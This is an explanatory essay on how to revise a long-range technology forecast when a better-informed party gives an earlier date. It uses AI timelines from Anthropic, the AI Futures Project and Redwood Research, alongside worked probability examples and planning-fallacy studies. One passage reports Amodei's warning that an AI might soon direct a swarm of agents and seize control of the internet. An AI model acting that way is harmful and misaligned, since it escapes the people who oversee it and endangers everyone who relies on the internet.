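# How to revise a long-range technology forecast when a better-informed party predicts a much earlier date

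## What does it mean for two timelines to disagree?

A timeline is a forecast of when an event will happen, such as the first working example of a new technology. Governments, investors and researchers who plan far ahead usually have their own timelines. Sometimes a person or organisation that knows the technology better, usually because it is building it, predicts a much earlier date. For example, the outside forecaster may expect the technology in fifteen years and the informed party in three. The informed party has seen the work in the laboratory, but it may also have a financial or reputational stake in the early date. How far the outside forecaster should revise their estimate depends partly on probability theory and partly on how accurate such parties have been before. People with very different amounts of inside knowledge predicted dates for the Soviet atomic bomb, the sequencing of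 the human genome and the self-driving car, and their predictions were years apart.

Forecasts about artificial intelligence are a current example. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research institute Epoch AI, has 2045 as his median for the full automation of remote work. The philosopher Toby Ord cites both in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay on how to plan when nobody knows the date. A year is only a summary of a forecast, so two people can give very different years while agreeing about a good deal, and the gap alone doesn't show that either is wrong.

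### A probability for every date

A properly stated timeline gives, for every date, the probability that the event will have happened by then. People often confuse the several ways of summarizing these probabilities. The median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The mode is the single most likely year. The 80% interval runs from the date by which the event has a 10% chance of having happened to the date by which it has a 90% chance, leaving a 10% chance that it happens before the interval and a 10% chance that it happens later or never.

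Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is as well known for short timelines as anyone in the field. Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's early 2026 timeline for an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its mode was 2028, its median was 2030, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of such an AI arriving by 2028, so on these figures the most likely year would probably pass without it. Ord also divides the probability by American presidential term, with 28% in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% from 2037 on. Ord fairly complains that most listeners would take "four years", the distance to the median at the time, to mean three to five years, when Kokotajlo put a 10% chance on the first year and another 10% on dates more than 25 years away.

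The right tail is the long stretch of small probabilities on the late side. Almost every timeline has one, because the event cannot happen earlier than today but could happen any number of years from now. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, gave another reason in a reply to a reader. It expects the supply of computing power and human researchers to grow more slowly further into the future, so any progress still missing by then would take more years to make, and the uncertainty spreads out over those years. In a curve with a long right tail, the median is some way later than the mode.

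Comparing the mode of one forecast with the median of another can exaggerate how much a forecaster's view has changed. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes superhuman AI arriving in 2027, which was the group's mode. They later added a note that their medians were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's own median was 2028 at publication and had moved to December 2030 by January 2026. Several newspapers, including the Guardian and the Washington Post, then compared the old mode with newer figures of a different kind, including the new median. The group corrected this mistake in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's timeline did lengthen, but measuring from 2027 to the end of 2030 overstates the delay by about a year.

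Ord's figures are also out of date. In April, the AI Futures Project moved its medians for AI of this level about a year and a half earlier (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, put the chance of such an AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, chiefly because of a report by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Kokotajlo's forecasts have shifted at least this much before. The group's reconstruction of his record gives a median of roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2027 by the end of 2022.

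### One machine, two timelines

In a hypothetical example, an outside forecaster's median date for a new machine is 15 years from now, and a better-informed party's is 3 years from now. Everybody agrees on what would count as having built it. Both timelines are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The machine is therefore as likely to take more than twice the median wait as less than half of it.

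Each timeline also has a log standard deviation, which sets its width. The outside forecaster's log standard deviation is 1, which puts about two thirds of the probability between 5.5 and 41 years. The informed party's is 0.6, which puts about two thirds between 1.6 and 5.5 years. The informed party therefore predicts an earlier date and is more confident in it.

| | Outside forecaster | Informed party |
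|---|---|---|
| Median | 15 years | 3 years |
| Log standard deviation | 1 | 0.6 |
| Chance within 3 years | 5% | 50% |
| Chance within 5 years | 14% | 80% |
| Chance within 10 years | 34% | 98% |
| Chance of more than 30 years | 24% | under 0.01% |
| 80% interval | 4 to 54 years | 1.4 to 6.5 years |
| Mode | 5.5 years | 2.1 years |

For a forecast with median m and log standard deviation s, the chance that the machine exists by year t is Φ(ln(t/m)/s), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. For the outside forecaster at three years, ln(3/15) is −1.61, and about 5% of the curve lies below that.

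A forecast of "three years" and a forecast of "fifteen years" disagree about how much probability to put on each date. In the table, the informed party gives a 50% chance that the machine will exist within three years, and the outside forecaster gives 5%. Neither forecast rules out either outcome, so if there is still no machine after three years, that does not contradict the informed party's timeline. The size of the disagreement depends on the date. It is greatest at about six and a half years, when the informed party is 90% sure that the machine will exist and the outside forecaster is 20% sure, so that would be the natural date for a bet between them.

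Somebody who asked each side for its most likely date, the mode, would hear "two years" and "five and a half years" and might conclude that they nearly agree. The gap would have shrunk from twelve years to less than four, though neither side had changed its probabilities. The comparison is even more misleading if one side gives its mode and the other its median, as happened in the newspapers. Any comparison has to use the same summary on both sides, and preferably more than one.

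Forecasters often disagree mostly about the late tail. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives separate timelines for an AI so good at coding that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than do without it, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Kokotajlo's 10%, 50% and 90% dates were January 2027, November 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's were June 2027, January 2030 and October 2070. Halstead's 10% and 90% dates were January 2027 and January 2050. All three 10% dates fall within five months of each other, so a reader who saw only those would think that the three forecasters agreed. But Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians are a little over two years apart, and their 90% dates are about forty years apart.

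These dates are also a rough test of whether a lognormal is a sensible shape to assume. Counting from mid-August 2026, Kokotajlo's three dates are about 5, 15 and 44 months away. Each of the later two is about three times the one before, which fits a lognormal with a log standard deviation of about 0.85. Lifland's dates are about 10, 41 and 530 months away. The second is about four times the first but the third is about thirteen times the second, and no lognormal fits that pattern. The lognormal is convenient, but its tail is too thin for a forecaster like Lifland, and it gives no probability to the machine never being built. For the fictitious machine, this matters little in the first ten years or so, and more after thirty.

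### How evidence changes a probability

The outside forecaster's 14% for the next five years is a prior, the probability held before seeing a piece of evidence. The probability held afterwards is the posterior. The forecaster gets from the prior to the posterior by using the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose the forecaster learns that the machine's maker has leased a factory. The forecaster thinks a maker who will deliver within five years has a 60% chance of having leased one by now, and a maker who won't has a 20% chance, since it might sign a lease out of optimism or to please investors. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 20, or 3. Out of a hundred situations like this one, the machine arrives within five years in 14, and about 8 of those include a lease. It doesn't arrive in time in the other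 86, and about 17 of those include a lease. So the machine arrives in time in about 8 of the 25 or so situations with a lease, which gives a posterior of roughly 33%.

The same calculation is quicker in odds, because posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. Prior odds of 14 to 86 times a likelihood ratio of 3 give posterior odds of 42 to 86, which is again a probability of 33%.

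The lease was strong evidence and more than doubled the probability, but the forecaster still thought the machine would probably not come within five years. News with a likelihood ratio of 1 should not change the forecast, however exciting it is. If the maker would have put out the same cheerful press release whether or not the machine was close, the release is no reason to move. The rule can also be used to measure how far apart the two sides are. Getting from the outside forecaster's 14% to the informed party's 80% takes a likelihood ratio of about 25, or nearly three pieces of news as strong as the lease, each independent of the others. That is a lot of evidence, but someone who works inside the laboratory could plausibly have that much.

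To update a whole timeline, the forecaster multiplies the prior probability of each date by the probability of seeing the evidence if the machine were to arrive on that date, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Evidence that fits early dates better than late ones moves the median earlier. It may barely change the shape of the right tail if the late dates all explain the evidence about equally well.

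### Being right, believing and acting

In the more useful sense, the informed party is right if its probabilities are reliable, so that events to which it gives 80% happen about 80% of the time, and if it sees something that others do not. "Right" could also mean that the machine arrives within three years. But that has a 50% chance of happening if the party's timeline is perfect and a 5% chance if the outside forecaster's is, so the outcome alone cannot show for certain who judged the evidence well.

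The outside forecaster must settle on a probability long before anyone can know which timeline is right. A forecaster can think the informed party is probably mistaken and still need to make a large revision, because giving the party's timeline even a modest weight in a weighted average of the two (a mixture) raises the chance of an early machine well above 5%. Forecasters who ask only whether they believe the party, and decide they don't, will tend to make the mistake of leaving the old forecast unchanged.

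How the forecaster should act depends on costs as well as probabilities. Two firms may both think there is a 14% chance that the machine will arrive within five years. One is about to build a plant that would last forty years. The machine would make the plant worthless, so the firm has good reason to wait or build something smaller. The other firm rents its equipment by the month and can carry on as before.

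## Are both parties predicting the same event with the same confidence?

In the hypothetical case, the outside forecaster and the informed party agree on what would count as having built the machine, and each has a full timeline. Real predictions usually reach other people as a sentence naming a year, which they compare with their own median. Before making that comparison, the outside forecaster should find out which event the informed party means, how probable the party thinks it is by that date, and what conditions the party is assuming. The date may also be a goal or part of a story rather than a forecast. Any of these differences can account for several years of the gap.

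In March 2025, Anthropic sent recommendations for a national AI plan to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In a blog post about them, it wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". To compare this prediction with another timeline, the forecaster has to know what Anthropic meant by "powerful AI" and how confident it was when it wrote "expect".

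### Which event?

A small change in the description of an event can move the forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

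Both questions were about what machines could do, not how quickly employers would adopt them, so slow adoption doesn't explain the difference. Depending on which question a reader looks up, AI researchers' median date is either within most people's working lives or in the next century. The 10% dates were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

Anthropic's event is the arrival of "powerful AI", a term Amodei (2024) introduced in *Machines of Loving Grace* for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and it can work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

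Even this is ambiguous. A task that "takes weeks" could mean weeks of a person's work or weeks of the AI's. At 10 to 100 times human speed, a week of the AI's work would equal between ten weeks and nearly two years of a person's, so the second reading sets a much harder test. It is also unclear whether Amodei was describing the least capable system that would count or one well above the threshold.

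Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried to make the prediction checkable in late 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He inferred from Amodei's description that powerful AI would be able to do the following:

- Carry out all or virtually all AI research and development, advancing the field without human help at least about as fast as human researchers would.
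- Carry out virtually all the research work that people can do remotely at any one company or laboratory, in most scientific fields, once it has enough background on the place.
- Do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

The prediction could come true without the AI having replaced anybody. There might not be enough computing power for it to do every job at once, though Greenblatt guesses there would be enough for over a quarter of the remote white-collar work in America. The company could also keep the system to itself. The prediction is about what an AI can do, so a forecaster who waits for changes in employment statistics is predicting a different event.

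Greenblatt would call the prediction clearly false if, by the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously could not do any of these things. He takes "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year and allows two more to be charitable. AI research is the easiest item to check, at least for people at the AI companies, and he thinks Anthropic's prediction clearly includes it. The definition is his own reading, and he asked to be corrected if he had misunderstood. It is also more useful for identifying a failure than a success. If an AI could do AI research by July 2027 but not most office jobs, people could reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic had been right.

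In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI more capable than everyone might be only one or two years away, but that many of its consequences for society might take a few years longer. He expected the disruption of half of entry-level white-collar jobs to take between one and five years. An outside forecaster could therefore predict that disruption several years after Amodei's date for the technology without disagreeing with him about the technology. This may explain some of the gap between Amodei and Erdil, whose 2045 median is for the full automation of remote work, though surely not all eighteen years or so.

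Forecasters also treat successive events as the same event. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, argued that an AI that could do all the engineering at an AI company might come one to four years before powerful AI. If one person forecasts the first and another forecasts the second, their dates could be years apart even though they expect the same course of events.

### How probable?

Anthropic and Amodei have stated their predicted date in several ways, some much stronger than others. Greenblatt collected the main statements in a footnote and guessed the probability each one implied. The rough figures below are his, except for the first row.

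| Statement | Wording | Probability it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, October 2024 | "could come as early as 2026" | Unclear, perhaps quite low |
| Anthropic's submission to the government, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Perhaps 25% by mid-2027 |
| The same submission | "will be built during this Administration" | Perhaps 80% by January 2029 |
| Anthropic's blog post on the submission, March 2025 | "we expect", for late 2026 or early 2027 | Over 50% by early 2027 |

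The blog post credited its prediction to Amodei's essay, but Amodei had added in the essay that powerful AI could also take much longer. The dates differ too, because "late 2026 or 2027" runs to the end of 2027, six months after Greenblatt's cut-off.

Greenblatt, whose own figure was about 6%, assumed for his analysis that Anthropic meant about 50% by early 2027. The 80% in the table allows a rough check. Suppose that Anthropic's timeline in March 2025 was a lognormal with a log standard deviation of 0.6, the same as the informed party's in the running example. An 80% chance by January 2029 would then imply a 50% chance by the start of July 2027. A log standard deviation of 0.4 would imply about 33% by that date, and one of 1 would imply about 63%. Greenblatt's 50% is therefore a reasonable reading, but the documents support a third or three fifths equally well.

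"Could" is a particularly weak basis for comparing forecasts. The outside forecaster in the running example gives the machine a 5% chance of arriving within three years, so he too can truthfully say that it could arrive by then. Suppose the informed party had said only that the machine could arrive "as early as" three years from now, and had meant this as its 10% date. Its median would be about six and a half years with a log standard deviation of 0.6, and nearly eleven with a log standard deviation of 1. The outside forecaster's 10% date is about four years, so in the second case the two sides would be about a year apart at the 10% date and four years apart at the median. Most of the original twelve-year gap would have come from comparing the informed party's 10% date with the outside forecaster's median.

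It also matters whose probability it is. Greenblatt knew of only two people at Anthropic with timelines this short, Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark, though he thought many of their colleagues expected powerful AI only somewhat later. An outside forecaster who treats the prediction as the pooled judgement of Anthropic's staff is assuming more support for it than is known to exist.

### What has Anthropic said since, and on what conditions?

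According to Redwood Research, Clark confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held something like the original prediction. Amodei hedged more in 2026. In a January essay, he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, but also that it could be "considerably further out". Later in the essay, he gave it "a decent chance" of arriving within one to two years and "a very strong chance" within the next few. Semafor opened its report on the essay with a sentence saying that such AI "could be two years away", which omitted that it could also take considerably longer.

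Two years from January 2026 is January 2028. Amodei could have given powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by then and a 35% chance of arriving by July 2027, and what he wrote in January would still have been accurate. That is a noticeably weaker claim than "we expect" it by early 2027. The wording alone doesn't show whether he had become less confident or was just choosing his words more carefully than whoever wrote the blog post. In the same essay, Amodei made the more specific prediction that AI might be only one to two years from the point where one generation of systems builds the next by itself. This is close to the first item in Greenblatt's definition, so if it happened on time, it would count for a lot under Greenblatt's test as well.

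In June 2026, Amodei made the next version explicitly conditional, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "we are likely to get" powerful AI if the scaling laws continue for only a year or two longer. Scaling laws are observed patterns in which AI systems improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. To compare this prediction with a timeline that has no such condition, the outside forecaster also needs the probability that the scaling laws will continue that long.

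Suppose that "likely" means a 70% chance if the scaling laws continue for long enough, that they have a 70% chance of doing so, and that powerful AI has a 5% chance of arriving in that time if they don't. The overall probability is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 50%. These inputs are made up, but they show how someone can call an event likely if a trend continues and still give it only about even odds overall. Amodei said in January that the trend was "not certain" to continue, so he presumably puts some probability on its stopping.

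People can also use a condition as an excuse afterwards. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by the middle of 2028, a defender could say that the scaling laws must have stopped and that the prediction was never tested. To prevent this, the party would have to say in advance which measurements would show that the laws had held. Otherwise the outside forecaster can only ask for an unconditional probability that accounts for every possible obstacle. Many published timelines have such conditions. Researchers in the Grace survey had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and some other forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

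Amodei has since given a shorter timeline for a different event. In September 2026 he warned that within six to twelve months an AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents and seize control of the whole internet, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reported. An AI might be able to do this without being better than Nobel Prize winners at biology or able to do most office jobs. Because that window runs from roughly March to September 2027, close to the original date for powerful AI, readers could easily mistake the warning for a restatement of the original prediction.

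Some of Anthropic's other warnings have no date that anyone could check. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, which covers the company's October 2026 share filing, describes an earlier warning about AI that can produce its own successors. Anthropic had said that AI could not yet do this but could do so sooner than people were ready for. The warning may well be right, but an outside forecaster can't get a probability for any particular year from it.

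### Forecasts, goals and scenarios

In late 2025 OpenAI gave March 2028 as its date for automated AI research. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, presented this as one of its "internal goals" and said the company might be quite wrong about the dates. Greenblatt, who quoted him in the Redwood Research post, could not tell how confident OpenAI was or to what extent the date was a prediction rather than an ambition.

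A company can sensibly set a goal it will probably miss, because a tight deadline can speed up the work and the company may need a date for planning hiring and equipment purchases. If the maker of the hypothetical machine has a median of five years, it might still give its engineers three. Treating March 2028 as OpenAI's median would therefore probably overstate how soon the company expects to succeed. The goal is still some evidence, because a company is unlikely to organize its work around a date it considers impossible. The outside forecaster should ask how likely the company thinks it is to meet the goal and, if nobody will say, should treat the date as somewhere in the early part of the company's timeline.

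*AI 2027*, the best-known short-timelines scenario, describes in detail one way that events could go, and its title year was earlier than its authors' median forecasts. Greenblatt places powerful AI about halfway between two milestones in the story: the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can do all parts of AI research better than the best humans, and an AI that can do the same for remote work in general. On Greenblatt's definitions, the story therefore reaches powerful AI in September 2027, about six months later than a literal reading of Anthropic's official prediction.

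A scenario tends to run early because its writers have to say what happens at each step and can't easily include a delay whose cause nobody has thought of. If the informed party in the running example wrote a scenario around its most likely year, the machine in it would arrive after 2.1 years, though the party's own forecast gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then.

A document can contain both a forecast and a thought experiment. To make the risks concrete, Amodei's January 2026 essay asked the reader to suppose that a "country of geniuses", 50 million strong, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should do about it. The forecast in that essay is the "decent chance" within one to two years. Quoting the thought experiment as his forecast would attribute to him a firmer date than he gave.

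### A claim about the machine that people can score

Suppose that the informed party in the running example had announced only that "the machine is three years away". After applying the checks, the outside forecaster could ask it to sign a statement like this:

> There is a 50% chance that, within three years of today, somebody will have built a machine that passes the agreed test in front of independent engineers. The machine counts whether or not it is for sale. If a war, a ban or a shortage of money prevents this, the event counts as not having happened.

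The party would also confirm that this is what it expects, not what it is aiming for. The outside forecaster would put 5% on the same statement. The statement doesn't specify who builds the machine, because both timelines are about when it will exist, and a rival might build it first. It also includes the obstacles, so neither side can later disown the forecast by citing unusual circumstances.

One date is not enough to judge the party's accuracy, however. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The party's probability at three years is 50%, so it scores 0.25 whether or not the machine arrives. The statement therefore needs a second line for five years, when the party's probability is 80% and the outside forecaster's is 14%. If the machine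 exists by then, the party scores 0.04 and the outside forecaster 0.74. If it doesn't, the party scores 0.64 and the outside forecaster 0.02.

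## Why might a party that knows more still be wrong about the date?

Once the informed party has signed the statement, its 50% chance within three years is a sincere forecast of the same event, so the twelve years between its median and the outside forecaster's are a real disagreement. The party's greater knowledge may not justify adopting its date, because it may know only a little more than the outside forecaster, or know a lot about things that hardly affect the date. People who build a technology also tend to give early dates for reasons unrelated to what they know.

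### How big is the lead?

In a May 2026 post, *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research guesses that having all the private information an employee at a leading AI company normally sees would be as useful to him as seeing now what he would know anyway in 2.5 months. The AI company staff he asked gave a similar median, though he did not do a proper survey and isn't very sure of the figure.

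Companies have sometimes had a longer lead than this. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, the first and longest stage of its training, about seven months before releasing it. For about ten months before it released o1 in September 2024, OpenAI also kept secret its work on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Shlegeris suspects there are fewer such secrets now, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after training and testing them. Anthropic held back its Mythos model in 2026 but still published test results a month after its staff began using it.

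An employee also sees only one company, and only part of it. Shlegeris guesses that being a technical employee closes more than half of the knowledge gap between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive. Insiders can also misjudge both their own work and their competitors'. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised the people who had worked on it, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model was much better than most people at the American companies seem to have expected.

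The gap between competitors is another rough measure of the insiders' advantage. In April 2026, DeepSeek said its new V4 model was three to six months behind the best models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If that is right, a competitor can do most of what the leading company can do within half a year. However, DeepSeek was describing its own product, and Shlegeris points out that developers of downloadable models have probably trained them partly on the output of stronger models. Their methods may therefore be further behind than their results. In their December 2024 essay *Is AI progress slowing down?*, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor also based their argument on the number of companies close to the state of the art. They estimated the insiders' advantage at a few months at most, and called that minor for a forecast of about three years.

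An ordinary forecaster shouldn't use the 2.5-month figure unchanged. Shlegeris often talks to AI company staff and hears a lot of gossip, so someone who only reads published work is further behind than he is. But he was also measuring how much the information would help him make AI go well. He thinks the most important things employees know concern how companies train their models to behave and how they deal with misuse. Little of that bears on when powerful AI will arrive. Half a year might be a fair guess for employees' lead over most outsiders, and a lead of two years would be surprising.

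The lead could grow, though. If a company's AI systems sped up its own research until it was well ahead of its rivals, it would have less reason to release its best models, and the gap between what it used and what it sold would widen. Companies are also selling more finished products, such as coding assistants, which reveal less about the underlying model. And when progress is faster, a two-month lead amounts to more progress. Shlegeris mentions some pressure in the other direction, such as a Californian law that requires companies to report every three months on the risks of models they use internally. If he is right overall, outsiders will find it hardest to check claims that powerful AI is close when those claims are most likely to be true.

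### A head start of months and a gap of years

A lead of 2.5 months is less than 2% of the twelve-year gap in the running example, and even a ten-month lead is only about 7% of it. A party with such a lead knows more about the present state of the technology, but the date also depends on how much work remains and how fast it will go.

A secret can justify a gap of years between the two forecasts, but only if it changes the expected rate of progress or the expected amount of work. Suppose the outside forecaster thinks the machine needs fifteen more units of work and expects its makers to complete one unit a year. If he learns that they are secretly 2.5 months further along than he thought, he should move his date from 15 years to about 14.8. To match the informed party's forecast of three years, he would have to learn that the work will go about five times as fast from now on, or that about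 four fifths of it is unnecessary. Learning that the pace, now one unit a year, doubles every year would nearly be enough, since the makers would then finish in about three and a half years.

Insiders have had a few secrets that would have changed outsiders' forecasts. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, before DeepMind published them. Shlegeris thinks knowing these laws would have helped outsiders predict progress. He also thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on tasks with many steps would not be enough for massive gains. An outsider who had known that would have moved their timeline later, so inside knowledge doesn't always favor an early date.

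Insiders have a much clearer advantage when predicting events only days or weeks away. In December 2025, a handful of accounts on the prediction site Polymarket bet that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. The bettors may have been lucky. But many people inside a company know its next release date, and knowing it would hardly help them predict whether powerful AI is three years away or fifteen.

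Some of the remaining work may also lie outside the laboratory, where the informed party has no inside knowledge. In Cotra and Narayanan's published conversation *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra summarizes Narayanan's idea that products such as self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to fail in real conditions before their makers can improve them. Collecting those failures takes time, and the public may not want to be test subjects. This matters a lot for a forecast of when a technology will be widely used, but less for Anthropic's prediction, which is only about what a system can do. Even so, a system might need some practice in real offices before it can do most remote office work.

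Events in late 2024 give limited evidence that AI insiders may not know how far they still have to go. For years, industry leaders had assured people that AI would keep improving as companies trained larger models. Then three news outlets reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models, and within about a month many insiders were saying that progress would come from somewhere else. Narayanan and colleagues concluded that insiders are guessing like everybody else. The change could also have been a well-informed response to bad news, and their essay called it premature to declare the old approach dead. But if insiders had really known how far that approach would take them, a few disappointing training runs should not have changed their story so quickly.

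The informed party could help by giving a second forecast that uses only public information, which it can do without revealing its secrets. If its median would be four years without the secrets and three with them, the secrets account for one year of the twelve-year gap, and the two sides can debate the other eleven using public evidence. If its median would be twelve years without them, nine years of the gap depend on information the outside forecaster can't see. He would then have to judge the party's honesty or rely on an independent inspector, as METR has been at Anthropic. For AI, the short lead suggests that most of the disagreement is about how to interpret evidence that both sides have.

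### People forecast from their plans

The planning fallacy is the tendency to be confident that one's own project will go as planned despite knowing that most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) studied it in university students, who had no investors and were not developing new technology.

The researchers first telephoned 37 psychology students in the final semester of a thesis course and asked each to predict, as accurately as possible, when they would hand in their thesis. They also asked for the date if everything went as well as possible, and if everything went as badly as possible. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis came in.

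| Prediction | Average | Students who finished by their own date |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 27.4 days | 11% |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 30% |
| Worst case | 48.6 days | 49% |

The students actually took 55.5 days on average, excluding four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than half finished even by their worst-case date. An informed party may therefore be wrong about its late dates as well as its median, so the outside forecaster shouldn't take too much reassurance from the informed party's 80% interval running to six and a half years.

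The predictions were still useful, because students who gave later dates tended to finish later (the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77). Someone who knew the size of the bias could have multiplied each student's best guess by about 1.6 to get a reasonable forecast, probably a better one than they could have made without asking the student.

The students might have named early dates to impress the researchers. To check, Buehler and colleagues told some students in a second study that its main purpose was to find out how accurate people's predictions were. This made no difference. On average, students in that study expected to take 5.8 days to finish an academic project and took 10.7. They were 74% sure of finishing when they said they would, but finished only 37% of the projects by then.

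In a third study, students thought aloud while making their predictions. About 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work and how it would probably go, 3% were about problems that might come up, and 1% were about problems they had had before. This suggests that planners add up the time for the steps they can foresee and leave out whatever they can't. Past delays should correct this error, but when the students explained why an earlier project had run late, they tended to blame unusual circumstances, which made each delay look like an exception.

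The fifth study comes closest to an outside forecaster's situation. Buehler and colleagues matched 123 neutral observers with 41 students who had an assignment to do. Every observer saw the student's prediction and deadline, along with the student's plans, how long the student usually took on such work, or both. On average, the students predicted 5.5 days and the observers predicted 8.5. The assignments took 6.8 days on average, so the students' predictions were 1.3 days too early and the observers' were 1.7 days too late. Almost half of the observers mentioned the student's past record in their reasoning, but only 2% of the students did.

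This result doesn't favor the outside view, because the observers were no more accurate than the students. The past record was partly responsible, since people in this experiment finished much sooner than they said they usually did. The average of the two groups' predictions, 7.0 days, was closer to the actual time than either group's prediction, though one experiment doesn't show that averaging always works.

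If the informed party underestimates by the same ratio as the thesis students, the planning fallacy explains only about two years of the twelve-year gap, since multiplying the party's three years by 1.6 gives about five. The bias could well be worse for a new technology, because its makers may not know all the steps, whereas a student knows what writing a thesis involves. Buehler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long equipment overhauls at power stations would take, even though the work was familiar. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same problem, lists research that found the bias in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

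The planning fallacy should distort a forecast less when the forecast doesn't come from a plan. If the informed party got its three years by listing the remaining problems and guessing how long each would take, the students' mistake applies directly. If it instead extended a trend that includes past delays, the forecast already accounts for much of the likely delay. Amodei's argument from scaling laws is closer to extending a trend, although someone still has to decide what level on the trend would count as powerful AI.

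### Optimists join the field, and the public hears the boldest

Even if no forecast came from an overconfident plan, forecasters would not be a random sample. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect quick progress in AI, whether from temperament or from their reading of history, are more likely to make it their career. Experts' forecasts therefore tend to be earlier than those of randomly chosen people who had learned as much. The same selection should occur when AI researchers choose whether to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

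Some made-up numbers show how strong this could be. Suppose a large group of students, if they all knew the facts, would give forecasts that differed only because of temperament, with a log standard deviation of 0.5. If only the most optimistic fifth enter the field, their typical forecast will be about half as long as the whole group's. An expert who says five years might have said ten with the same knowledge but an average temperament. Training doesn't remove the bias, because it was there before the training.

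AI Impacts found the expected pattern in a collection of past predictions. The median AGI researcher gave a date about two decades earlier than the median researcher elsewhere in AI, and AI researchers gave earlier dates than people outside the field. But the samples were small, with only 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers since 2000. AI Impacts also accepts that the specialists may have given earlier dates because they knew more, so it treats the gap between the groups as roughly the most that selection could account for. The statements also come from a time when many people expected human-level AI to be several decades away, so they don't justify adding two decades to a forecast of three years.

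A second selection effect affects which forecasts the public hears. Among people who know a technology well, the one with the most surprising date is the most likely to get a headline. Anthropic's date may be an example, since Greenblatt knew of only two people there with timelines that short.

The earliest of several forecasts tends to be too early even when nobody is biased. Suppose ten informed parties each forecast the arrival of a machine that will arrive in 10 years. Their forecasts are right on average but scattered, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in the natural log, the same as the width of the informed party's timeline in the running example. About two thirds of such forecasts fall between 5.5 and 18 years. The lowest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.54 standard deviations below the middle, so the earliest of the ten forecasts will typically be 10 × e^(−1.54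 × 0.6), or about 4 years.

A reader who hears only that party will think, correctly, that a well-informed organization expects the machine in four years. But any one of the ten, chosen in advance, had only a 6% chance of saying four years or less, while there was nearly an even chance that at least one of them would. The earliest forecast gets earlier as the number of parties grows. The earliest of three would typically be 6 years, and the earliest of a hundred about 2. Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. The highest bidder for an oil field is often the one who has overestimated the oil by the most.

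A forecaster can correct for this by asking how many other parties could have made the announcement and what they predict. If the informed party is the only organization building the machine, this correction doesn't apply. If its forecast is the earliest from ten equally skilled parties, three years is typical when the middle forecast is about seven and a half. The correction is smaller if the parties share information. If half the variance in their errors comes from shared mistakes, the earliest of the ten forecasts would typically be a little over five years when the true date is ten years away. Asking the other parties wouldn't reveal or remove those shared mistakes.

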